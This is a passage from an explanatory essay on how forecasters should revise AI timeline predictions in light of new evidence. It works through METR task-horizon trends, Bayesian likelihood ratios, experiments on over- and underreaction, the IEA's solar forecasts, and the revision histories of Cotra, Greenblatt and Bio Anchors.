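He reached that total by judgement. A more formal calculation could easily have gone wrong, because several of his surprises overlap. Better coding agents probably explain much of the growth in revenue and of the faster research at Anthropic. Suppose each of these three developments alone would justify a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 77%. But if good coding agents nearly always lead to the other two, the combined ratio is little more than 1.5, and the probability should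 rise only to about 60%.

### Two growth rates and one measurement

This example is illustrative, but its numbers resemble METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A forecaster thinks the task time horizon doubles either every seven months or every four, and gives each rate a 50% chance. The best model's horizon is 5 hours. After 2.4 months, a new model's horizon is measured at 12 hours.

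The slow trend predicted 6.3 hours and the fast one 7.6. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural log scale, so about two thirds of measurements fall within a factor of 1.65 of the true value. If s is the gap between the log of the measurement and the log of the slow trend's prediction, f the same gap for the fast trend, and σ the measurement error, the likelihood ratio in favour of the fast trend is

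exp((s² − f²) / (2σ²)).

With s at 0.64 and f at 0.46, the ratio (1 − f)/(1 − s) is about 1.5, which raises the forecaster's belief in the fast trend from 50% to 60%.

A model that more than doubles the record in ten weeks should move the forecast only slightly. The slow and fast trends' predictions for that point differ by only 20%, much less than the typical measurement error, so a forecaster can't use the result to tell them apart. After a full year, the slow trend predicts a record of 16 hours and the fast trend predicts 40. If the measured record is then 40 hours, that result is about 4.9 times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one, and belief in the fast trend rises from 50% to 83%.

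The extra time elapsed matters more than how many more hours the model reaches. If the first model had landed exactly on the fast trend, at 7.6 hours, the ratio would have been 1.07 and belief would have risen to only 52%. For a result on the fast trend, the logarithm of the ratio grows with the square of the time elapsed, so waiting five times as long gives 25 times as much evidence.

Suppose the milestone requires a task time horizon of 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 5 hours would take about 60 months on the slow trend and 35 on the fast one. Raising the probability of the fast trend from 50% to 60% moves the probability-weighted average date forward by two and a half months, and raising it from 50% to 83% moves the date forward by eight and a half.

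The example overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the starting value of 5 hours as exact. If that measurement has the same error as the later one, the ratios fall to 1.2 and 2.2, and belief in the fast trend rises to 55% after the first result or 69% after the full year. Real measurements can also be noisier. An error of 0.5 would put a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 32 hours around an estimate of 12 hours, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

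Both trends predicted less than 12 hours, so perhaps neither is right. A third trend, with a doubling time of two months, would have predicted 11.5 hours. If the forecaster had initially given that trend a 5% probability, the new result would have raised it to about 9%. No measurement could have raised it from an initial probability of zero.

### Cotra's forecast after seven weeks

Cotra had to interpret almost the same result. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest task time horizon at 50% success that METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and 20% to more than about 40. Growth since 2019, at a little under two doublings a year, implied less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because recent growth might have been faster.

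In February, METR estimated a task time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In early March, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence) that her January forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that AI agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

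She knew the 12-hour figure was too noisy to take literally, so she looked at the tasks themselves. METR had 19 that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Outside METR's tests, agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months, although these jobs came with unusually precise specifications. With ten months of fast progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

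Cotra also had an argument that didn't depend on the new result. Very long tasks are often collections of shorter ones, so an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to manage much larger projects by dividing them up. Task time horizons would then start growing faster than exponentially. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

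The new measurement accounts for only part of her revision. Her January median implied a doubling time of about 5.7 months, counting from the release of Opus 4.5. Keeping that pace but starting from 12 hours in February gives about 45 hours by the end of December. Reaching 100 hours requires a doubling time of about three and a half months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives roughly that doubling time for METR's 2025 data, and calls the measured jump at the start of 2026 unreliable.

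The faster pace was already in the data when Cotra made her first forecast. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and extending that trend from Opus 4.5 gives about 60 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra had put only a 20% chance on anything above 40 hours. Her March revision was probably closer to the truth, but part of it corrected for her giving the recent trend too little weight in January. A single noisy result published a few weeks later couldn't have justified the whole revision.

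News since then supports the revision. The Information reported that in September Astra could finish tasks about a working week long. If that is right, AI had reached the top of Cotra's January range with almost four months to go. Another four months at the reported growth rate would raise the task length to about 85 hours.

One of her numbers stayed the same. In January she had given a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, a leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high. After Opus 4.6, it seemed about right to her again, so the new evidence had roughly offset their advice. She added that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that ruled out AI research being automated soon. Wiblin quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who made a similar point that month and described forecasters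 as "flying blind". Losing a reliable measure should widen a forecast in both directions, because a slowdown also becomes harder to notice.

### When the milestone fails to arrive

Time passing without the milestone is also a result, and how far it should move the forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose the milestone had a 30% chance of arriving this year under one hypothesis and a 2% chance under another. If the year ends without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, in favour of the slower hypothesis. If the milestone had no real chance of arriving this year under either hypothesis, its absence does not favour one over the other.

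How far the median date should recede follows from the forecaster's assumptions about how the milestone comes about.

| Assumption | Change in the median date per year without the milestone |
|---|---|
| Known trend and known threshold | None, while the trend holds |
| Known trend, with arrival equally likely at any time in a fixed period | Half a year later |
| Known, constant yearly chance | One year later |
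| Constant but unknown yearly chance, using Laplace's rule | Two years later |

If the chance of reaching the milestone is known to be 5% each year, the median forecast is always about thirteen and a half years away. A year without the milestone doesn't change the chance for the next year, so the median date becomes exactly one year later. On this assumption, a forecaster is correct to keep putting the milestone about thirteen and a half years away, even though they may seem never to learn.

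If the yearly chance of success is unknown, each year without success suggests that it is low. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed initially assuming that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally probable. After N failures and no successes, the probability of success on the next trial is then 1/(N + 2). Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He counted 64 failed years from the founding of AI research in 1956 to the start of 2020, which gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and 20% by 2036. The chance of at least k more failures is (N + 1)/(N + k + 1), so the median is N + 1 years away. In 2020 the median was 65 years away, or about 2085. One more failed year moved it to 66 years away, or about 2087.

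Davidson thinks the rule is badly wrong about AGI, because it implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on what would have been reasonable for other ambitious technologies. A value of 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson's estimate was higher when he counted growth in the resources that go into AI instead of years. Research effort and computing power have been growing quickly, so a few years can contain many trials. With central assumptions, counting growth in researcher-years gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and counting growth in computing power gave 15%. He combined several versions, kept some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with other plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%.

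The lower the starting chance, the less each failure should move the forecast. Under Laplace's rule, the first failed year cuts the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. If the chance starts at 1 in 300, the first failure cuts it only to 1 in 301. Davidson therefore concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

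Davidson deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be to the goal. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend to a threshold uses that information, so a year without the milestone has a different meaning. If the task time horizon is 5 hours, the threshold is 2,000 hours and the doubling time is four months, the milestone is 35 months away. A year later, if growth has kept to the trend, the task time horizon is 40 hours and the milestone is 23 months away. The forecast date hasn't moved, because the forecaster never expected the milestone in that year.

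In practice the threshold is uncertain. If the trend passes a possible value and the milestone hasn't arrived, that value is ruled out. Suppose the trend is reliable but the threshold is so uncertain that the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next six years. The median forecast is then three years away. If two years pass without the milestone, four years remain and the median is two years away, one year later than the original date.

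If a date based on a trend slips by a full year every year, either the trend or the threshold is wrong. The forecaster can tell which by checking whether the measured quantity grew as predicted.

### How people weigh evidence in experiments

All these calculations assume that a forecaster can judge how strong a piece of evidence is. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, usually with problems simple enough to have a correct answer. Edwards concluded in *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013, first published in 1968) that people revise their opinions in an orderly way but by too little. They needed between two and five observations to revise as much as they should have after one.

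One such experiment, described in EPFL's summary of the research, used two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other with the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag and drew 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. If eight are red and four are blue, the blue chips cancel four of the reds, and the remaining four give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that the bag is mostly red, which is a probability of 97%. Edwards's estimate of two to five observations implies that people would answer between 66% and 84%.

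Edwards attributed most of this to difficulty in combining evidence. People understood what a single chip meant but did not properly combine the evidence from several. If forecasters have the same difficulty, it should help to estimate a likelihood ratio for each new result and multiply the ratios on paper, after allowing for results that overlap.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found that people sometimes overreact as well. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2012, first published in 1992), they distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is its strength and the credibility of the writer is its weight. According to Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. They overreact to striking results from small samples and underreact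 to moderate results from large ones. Edwards had mostly used large samples of moderate strength, which would explain why he found people cautious.

In Griffin and Tversky's original study, participants answered 92.5% when the evidence was strong but had little weight, and 64.5% when it was weaker but had more weight, although Bayes' rule gave 88% in both cases. *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test with 111 people at Durham University, using real dice and payments that rewarded accurate beliefs. Each ten-sided die in one cup had six white faces and four blue, and the colours were reversed in the other cup. Five whites out of five and eleven out of seventeen are equally good evidence for the first cup, because both leave a surplus of five whites. Participants reacted more to the small, one-sided samples, but the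 average difference was 6 percentage points, compared with 21 in the original study. Once the analysis allowed for their dislike of risk, it also showed that they reacted too little to both kinds of sample.

The measurement of Opus 4.6 resembles five out of five, because it was a striking figure based on a few long tasks. The faster growth since 2024 resembles eleven out of seventeen, because many models were each a little ahead of the old trend. A forecaster who shares this bias would overreact to the Opus 4.6 measurement and underreact to the faster growth. Cotra's two forecasts fit that pattern, as do Todd's 2025 forecasts, which fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. But two people are too few to test the theory.

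*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested a wider range of evidence strengths than earlier studies had. The researchers showed 500 people one card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. The decks had different mixes of spades and diamonds, which the researchers varied to make the card more or less informative. Participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two thirds as strong as it was. They switched from overreaction to underreaction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Phillips and Edwards had already noticed in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966) that people became less cautious as each piece of evidence became less informative.

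Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to their results, and we can apply it to the example of the two growth rates. People who behaved like their average participant would treat the ratio of 1.5 as nearly 1.6 and end at 61% instead of 60%. They would treat the ratio of 4.9 as 3.5 and end at 78% instead of 83%. Both errors are modest, but the participants knew exactly how many cards of each suit were in the decks, and their errors grew when the researchers made the problem more complicated. Nobody knows exactly how likely an AI benchmark result is under each growth rate, so a forecaster's errors may well be larger.

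The same pattern appeared outside card games. In a second experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after a scored or missed shot. They overreacted in the first quarter, when one basket is weak evidence of the final result, and underreacted in the fourth, when it is strong evidence. Prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, moved too much when the outcome was months away, and either too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that economic forecasters in surveys also overreact more at longer horizons.

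A milestone several years away is like a game in its first quarter, which suggests that people will overreact to most individual AI releases. But how forecasters frame the question may matter too. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave participants the same information and asked some questions about the underlying state of affairs and others about future outcomes. People underreacted when judging the underlying state and overreacted when predicting outcomes. After a new result, a forecaster may therefore adjust too little when asking which growth rate is correct and too much when predicting next year's task time horizon.

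## Small steps or a jump

Small revisions are right when the evidence comes as many weak, independent signals. Suppose a year brings twenty developments, each 1.1 times as probable if a milestone is near as if it is far off. A forecaster who starts with a 50% probability that the milestone is near should raise it by less than two and a half points after each development, but should end the year at 87%. Someone who dismissed each signal as too small to matter would still be at 50%.

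A jump is right when one observation nearly rules out a hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AI agents will struggle with week-long tasks until 2028. If the chance of agents finishing such tasks in 2026 was only 1% under that view and 30% under the rival view, the forecaster should drop from 80% to 12% as soon as it happens. The essay collection *Read the Sequences* similarly advises a small shift and some patience when the evidence against a belief is weak, but says that a theory that makes exact predictions is in doubt after one failure.

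Technology forecasters often face an intermediate case, a possible regime change, which is a lasting change in the process behind a trend, such as a new growth rate. Each measurement may be only weak evidence of whether the change has happened, but together they should sometimes move the forecast a long way within a few months.

### The average of two trends

In the earlier example of two growth rates, with doublings every seven months or every four, the slow trend reaches the milestone in about 60 months and the fast one in about 35. A forecaster who thinks both are equally likely might average the two dates and forecast 48 months, which matches neither trend. If the date for each trend has a standard deviation of five months, the milestone has about a 2% chance of arriving within three months of the midpoint and a 23% chance of arriving within three months of the fast trend's date.

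Splitting the difference is still a sensible way to make a single near-term forecast. After a year the slow trend gives 16 hours and the fast one 40, so a forecast of 26 hours is wrong by a factor of only 1.6 whichever trend is right. After three years the halfway forecast is wrong by a factor of nearly four, but by then the data will fit one trend better and the forecaster should have stopped splitting the difference.

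The table shows how quickly that should happen if the fast trend is correct. It assumes that METR measures a new model every three months, with the same error as in the earlier example, and that each result falls exactly on the fast trend. One forecaster starts with an open mind, while the other is a sceptic who initially gives the fast trend only a 10% chance.

| Months of data | Open-minded forecaster's belief in the fast trend | Sceptic's belief in the fast trend | Sceptic's average arrival date (months from start) |
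|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 58 |
| 3 | 52% | 11% | 58 |
| 6 | 62% | 15% | 57 |
| 9 | 80% | 31% | 53 |
| 12 | 95% | 69% | 43 |
| 15 | More than 99% | 96% | 36 |

The sceptic's probability hardly changes for six months and then rises by 15, 38 and 28 points, because the two trends' predictions diverge and make each new result stronger evidence than the last. Between the ninth and twelfth months, the average arrival date moves ten months earlier. A sceptic who limited each change to five points would be at about 30% after fifteen months, when the evidence supports 96%. Separating the trends would take longer with real data, where the starting value is uncertain, but the large changes would still come after the small ones.

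Todd faced the same choice in 2025, and he forecast halfway between the slower and faster trends. In March the faster trend was only about a year old, so this was defensible. It was harder to defend in August, when he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He reports that AI scored 40% a year before that date. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow, which probably contributed to the error. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts became more accurate.

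Writing down a separate prediction for each trend would have helped him notice sooner. When a forecaster predicts only the midpoint, a result on the fast trend looks like a modest miss and is easy to excuse. With separate predictions, the same result matches the one for the fast trend and misses the one for the slow trend.

### Evidence for small steps

The advice to revise in small steps rests largely on one study of a forecasting tournament. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast world events for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. Half of the 481 questions closed within 81 days, and people could change their answers whenever they liked.

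The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the probability assigned to the wrong answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. They randomly split each person's questions in half, measured revising habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this fifty times.

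Forecasters who revised in small steps did better. An untrained forecaster with otherwise average habits would score 0.33 with a typical revision of 10 percentage points and 0.39 with one of 31 points (lower is better). Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, while those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, revised by 11 points at a time and made about five forecasts per question. Ordinary forecasters revised by 20 points and made two.

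These results don't show that people should keep their revisions small, and Atanasov and colleagues warn against reading them that way. Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. By their last forecasts, the size of their revisions mattered much less. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger or smaller revisions. Shrinking the revisions made the final scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made the scores 0.3% better. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones.

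Another of their tests seems inconsistent with the simulation. Most people's forecasts fluctuated more than a perfect Bayesian's should, and only those who took small steps came close to the right amount of fluctuation. Perhaps people reacted to noise along the way but didn't become nearly certain at the end, when the evidence justified it.

Training gives better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers assigned it at random. About an hour of instruction in using base rates, combining sources and updating on news made revisions 12% smaller and forecasts more accurate. The researchers estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy, although the course did not include advice to make them. The instruction on base rates may have given people better starting forecasts, so they had less need for large corrections.

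Forecasters can more safely copy the habit of revising often. Frequent revisers were no better than others at first, but they improved as a question went on. They also read more of the news linked on the tournament's website.

A three-month tournament question is very different from a technology timeline, and nobody in the study had to judge whether growth over several years had sped up or slowed down. On most of the questions, timing mattered and the event did not happen. On the rest, which included those where something did change, the link between small steps and accuracy was about a third as strong and could have been chance, though only 165 people had answered enough of these questions to be included. The researchers also caution that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, where data come in a few very informative steps. AI releases also come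 in a few steps, but each one is much less informative than a trial.

### Who sees a change too early or too late

Companies have both overreacted and underreacted to signs of change in technology. Massey and Wu (2005) recount in *Detecting Regime Shifts* that Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers investing in X-ray manufacturing in the late 1980s and took it for a fundamental shift. Xerox moved significant resources into the method, but the shift never came. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, and it lost its dominance of the American market. Anecdotes like these can't show when each mistake is likely, so Massey and Wu ran three experiments.

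In each one, a computer drew balls from an urn that held mostly red balls. Before any draw it might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. Participants knew the mix in each urn and the chance of a switch. If o is the odds before a draw that the switch has already happened, q the chance of a switch before each draw, and d the number of times more likely a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one, then after a blue ball the odds become

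d × (o + q) / (1 − q).

After a red ball, the forecaster divides by d instead of multiplying. With a 20% chance of a switch and urns mixed 90 to 10, d is 9, and a blue ball on the first draw should raise the probability of a switch from zero to 69%. With a 2% chance and urns mixed 60 to 40, d is 1.5, and the same ball should raise it to only 3%. In that case it takes seven blue balls in a row to make a switch more likely than not.

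People responded to the balls and paid too little attention to the urns and the chance of a switch. In one experiment, 50 students at the University of Chicago predicted the colour of the next ball. When switches were rare and the urns similar, they first predicted blue when the chance that a switch had happened was, on average, only 11%. When switches were common and the urns very different, they waited until it was 90%. Slowness explains only part of the 90%, because a single blue ball under those conditions raises the correct probability from around 20% to over 75%, so even a perfect forecaster would usually first predict blue well above 50%. Jumps like this don't explain the 11%, because the probability rises in small steps when switches are rare and the urns similar, and the students could have waited until it was near 50%.

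In another experiment, Massey and Wu removed this difficulty by using sequences for which the right answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. People still gave answers that were too high when switches were rare and the urns similar, and too low in the opposite conditions. Of the 32 participants, 29 mostly followed this pattern. In a follow-up, *Learning to detect change* (2013), Li, Massey and Wu found that performance improved with practice on average, but that people learned virtually nothing in some of the twelve conditions.

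The students' errors also depended on how they had to answer. Those who stated a probability after every ball adjusted it too little in eleven of twelve conditions, while those who had to choose a colour changed their prediction 42% more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that people asked for a probability stay close to their previous number, while people choosing between two colours can't make small adjustments. If AI forecasters behave similarly, those who publish percentages will tend to revise them too slowly, and those who ask themselves whether the trend has broken will tend to say yes too soon.

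Like Griffin and Tversky's experiments, this suggests that AI forecasters will overreact to one model's result and underreact to a year of results. Massey and Wu add that people are especially prone to overreact when changes are rare, as changes in growth rate probably are. The comparison is loose because AI forecasters aren't told the probability of a change (q) or how informative each signal is (d).

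### How often technologies jump

Past cases give some evidence of how often trends break. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its past trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year. If a new development now takes it to 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

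Across 37 technological trends, Grace (2020) reports ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress and another five that added between ten years and a hundred. The researchers deliberately looked for technologies that had jumped, so these counts don't show that jumps are common. AI Impacts (2019) says the sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of those, or 4 in 50, would survive closer study, but it warns that even this may be too high. If the 50 histories averaged fifty years each, a technology's chance of such a jump in any one year would be around one in 600.

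These thresholds are enormous by the standards of AI. At a doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress in the task time horizon is 17 doublings, enough to take a model from 5-hour tasks to tasks of about 360 working years. Wiblin judged Anthropic's Mythos to be three months ahead of schedule, far short of ten years. A forecaster should therefore give little probability to a single release that covers all the remaining progress to a distant milestone.

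AI Impacts' count of jumps provides little evidence about changes in growth rate, because a trend can double its speed without a jump, as the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to have done in 2024. One such change in a few years of data is too little to estimate how often they happen, but it is enough to suggest that a forecaster who assigns almost no probability to another is overconfident.

### Solar power and the wrong growth rate

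The International Energy Agency (IEA), which monitors energy for mostly wealthy, Western countries, is a well-known case of revising solar power forecasts too slowly. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, reports that the IEA's annual World Energy Outlooks from 2002 to 2010 forecast that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015, but the world added 50.

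The agency repeatedly raised its figures, so it clearly noticed that solar power was growing. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* shows that in each outlook the agency moved the starting point up to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly additions would stay at about that level. It was updating the level of yearly additions but leaving their growth rate at roughly zero.

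A forecaster who updates the starting figure each year but still predicts flat additions never catches up with a growing trend. If annual additions grow by 30% a year, a forecast that they will stay flat is 23% too low after one year and 73% too low after five. The next year's forecast starts 30% higher but has the same percentage errors.

Later outlooks repeated the pattern. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* describes a critique of the 2015 outlook, whose main scenario kept yearly additions below their 2013 level until at least 2035. Bloomberg New Energy Finance forecast continued growth that year, so the information for a better projection was available. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario in the 2018 outlook had demand for solar panels falling steadily to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035.

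The agency defends these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The main scenario shows what would follow from governments' policies and stated plans, as Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* describes. If governments then adopt stronger policies, solar power can grow faster than in the scenario without anyone having made a mistake. This is a fair point about a technology that relied on subsidies for years.

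But even a scenario with fixed policies needs an assumption about how much people will build as panels get cheaper, and the IEA's assumption was repeatedly too low. The agency has advertised the outlook as the "most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections", according to pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), and Unearthed says many readers took the scenarios at face value. A review of the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, summarised in pv magazine, found that the agency had projected energy demand fairly accurately but had largely underestimated solar power. Both projections came from the same kind of scenario, so the fixed-policy format can't be the whole explanation, although new policies probably affect solar power more than total demand.

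The scenario defence also doesn't apply to the figures that the agency does call forecasts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency's new forecast for wind and solar additions in 2021 was nearly 40% higher than its forecast from a year earlier. The agency had expected the pandemic to do more damage, which helps explain this revision, but it was one of many upward revisions over a decade.

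### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has revised his timeline in both directions. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. He lowered this to 15% that summer in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

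Greenblatt had thought it plausible that a large increase in reinforcement learning would give models a task time horizon of about eight hours by the time GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on the tasks METR was using at the time. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 days, but Greenblatt suspected that an earlier model, o3, had given the trend a one-time boost. He predicted a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in four years. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, and he put the chance of that success rate by then at only about 25%. He also expected fully automated research to take well over a year more.

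A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have cared more about making GPT-5 cheap to run than making it impressive. But Greenblatt had looked at seven months of progress, not just GPT-5. His figure of 170 days looks more questionable now. It is about halfway between 135 and 210, so his forecast had the same weakness as Todd's, whether or not he averaged the two numbers.

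Then two models from late 2025, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, did significantly better than he expected. He writes that this did not change his view much by itself, because some models will always be larger jumps than others. METR's revised figures support his caution. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, a doubling time of 170 days gives about 330 minutes by the release of Opus 4.5, which METR measured at 320. But Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again in February 2026, even after he had allowed for the earlier models. Redwood Research reports that by March he put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%.

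A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule will often revise a forecast more after the second surprise than after the first, even if they took the first seriously. Suppose the forecaster gives a change of growth rate a 5% chance, and a surprisingly good model is four times as likely if the rate has changed. The first such model raises the probability to 17%, and a second raises it to 46%. The second increase is more than twice as large, although the two models are equally strong evidence.

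This works only if the second surprise is new information. A model that builds on a strong predecessor will usually be above the old trend too, because it inherits its lead. It is evidence of faster growth only if it also beats a trend that starts from the predecessor's level. Greenblatt applied roughly this test when he judged Opus 4.6 against what he expected after Opus 4.5.

He had other reasons besides the models. He had seen AI agents complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the agents could easily check their own work. He had expected the task time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed about twenty times as long. He also expected companies to train much larger models in 2026. But he thought AI's judgement was still poor and was improving more slowly than its other skills. He calls his probabilities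 unstable. In the week before he published, he thought about it more and moved towards a longer timeline.

### Telling the two faults apart

The usual sign that a forecaster is revising too gradually is a long run of corrections in the same direction. If corrections were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would all go the same way one time in 16, and fifteen in a row about one time in 16,000. The agency, like anyone else who followed its solar outlooks, could have predicted the direction of the next revision.

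A run of revisions in the same direction can also occur when the forecaster has made no error. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance of happening this year should lower that figure each month it doesn't happen, and nine times out of ten the figure will reach zero without ever rising. Formal tests of a forecaster's revisions have to allow for this. A simpler check is to compare each revision with the measurement that prompted it. If the measured quantity keeps exceeding the forecast, as solar installations did, the assumed growth rate is probably too low.

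A forecaster who overreacts shortens the timeline after a strong release, lengthens it after a weak one and ends up about where they started. Greenblatt's forecast fits this pattern, going from 25% to 15% and back to 26%. But one reversal is weak evidence of overreaction, and his steps of about ten points were no larger than a typical superforecaster's. A single large revision, such as the one the AI Futures Project made in November 2026, isn't by itself a sign of either fault.

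When Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in 2025, he seemed to be overreacting to a disappointing model, but he did so partly because he expected growth to slow back towards the old trend. By March 2026 he put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months. If he had assumed that rate in August 2025, month-long tasks at 80% success would have been about two and a half years away instead of four, and he would have had much less reason to lengthen his timeline.

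## Two published records of revision

Two records of revision are longer than Greenblatt's and detailed enough for readers to distinguish changes due to new evidence from changes due to new inputs, models or definitions. One began with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, and the other is the AI Futures Project's series of forecasts since April 2025.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In her report, usually called "Bio Anchors", Cotra forecast when developers would have enough computing power to train a transformative AI. She estimated how much computation the training would take and how quickly the available amount was growing, then calculated when this exponential trend would reach the required amount.

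Nobody knew how much computation such an AI would need, so Cotra used comparisons with biology as anchors. For one, she assumed that it would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain, with versions for AI that had to plan over seconds, weeks or years. For another, she added up all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the history of evolution. She then took a weighted average of the anchors. She measured supply in effective computing power, which counts both the amount of hardware available and how efficiently algorithms use it. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

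By 2022, Cotra had brought her own median forward to about 2040, partly because her definition of transformative AI had become more specific and somewhat less demanding, and partly because larger models had kept improving, some faster than she expected.

In 2023 Tom Davidson revised the model itself, adding a term for AI speeding up its own development. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043 without any new measurement. Two years later John Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare the inputs with what had happened since 2020. With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gave 2030.

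Scott Alexander goes through Crox's comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast companies would increase spending and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their large error was on algorithms, where they expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year and it improved by about 200%. Effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

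Alexander puts the gap between the best AI of 2020 and the average anchor at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long closing that gap would take at different growth rates. The first row implies that hardware alone would grow about 2.8-fold a year, and the next two rows use the same figure.

| Assumption about algorithms and hardware | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Years to grow a trillionfold |
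|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as in her main source | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as they actually did | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

This division is cruder than Cotra's model, so it gives earlier dates, but it shows that most of the error came from the figure for algorithms. Correcting that figure removes nearly nine of the ten surplus years.

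Her main source for that figure was a study of six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra cut this to about 30% because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative AI. In the table, her adjustment accounts for about four years of the error, and the study itself accounts for another five. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between tasks and is slowest on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Recognising images at the 2012 standard was an easy task by then.

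Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The anchors drew far more criticism but mattered much less. A tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by 1.8 years at her growth rate and by less than a year at the actual rate. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the one based on a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

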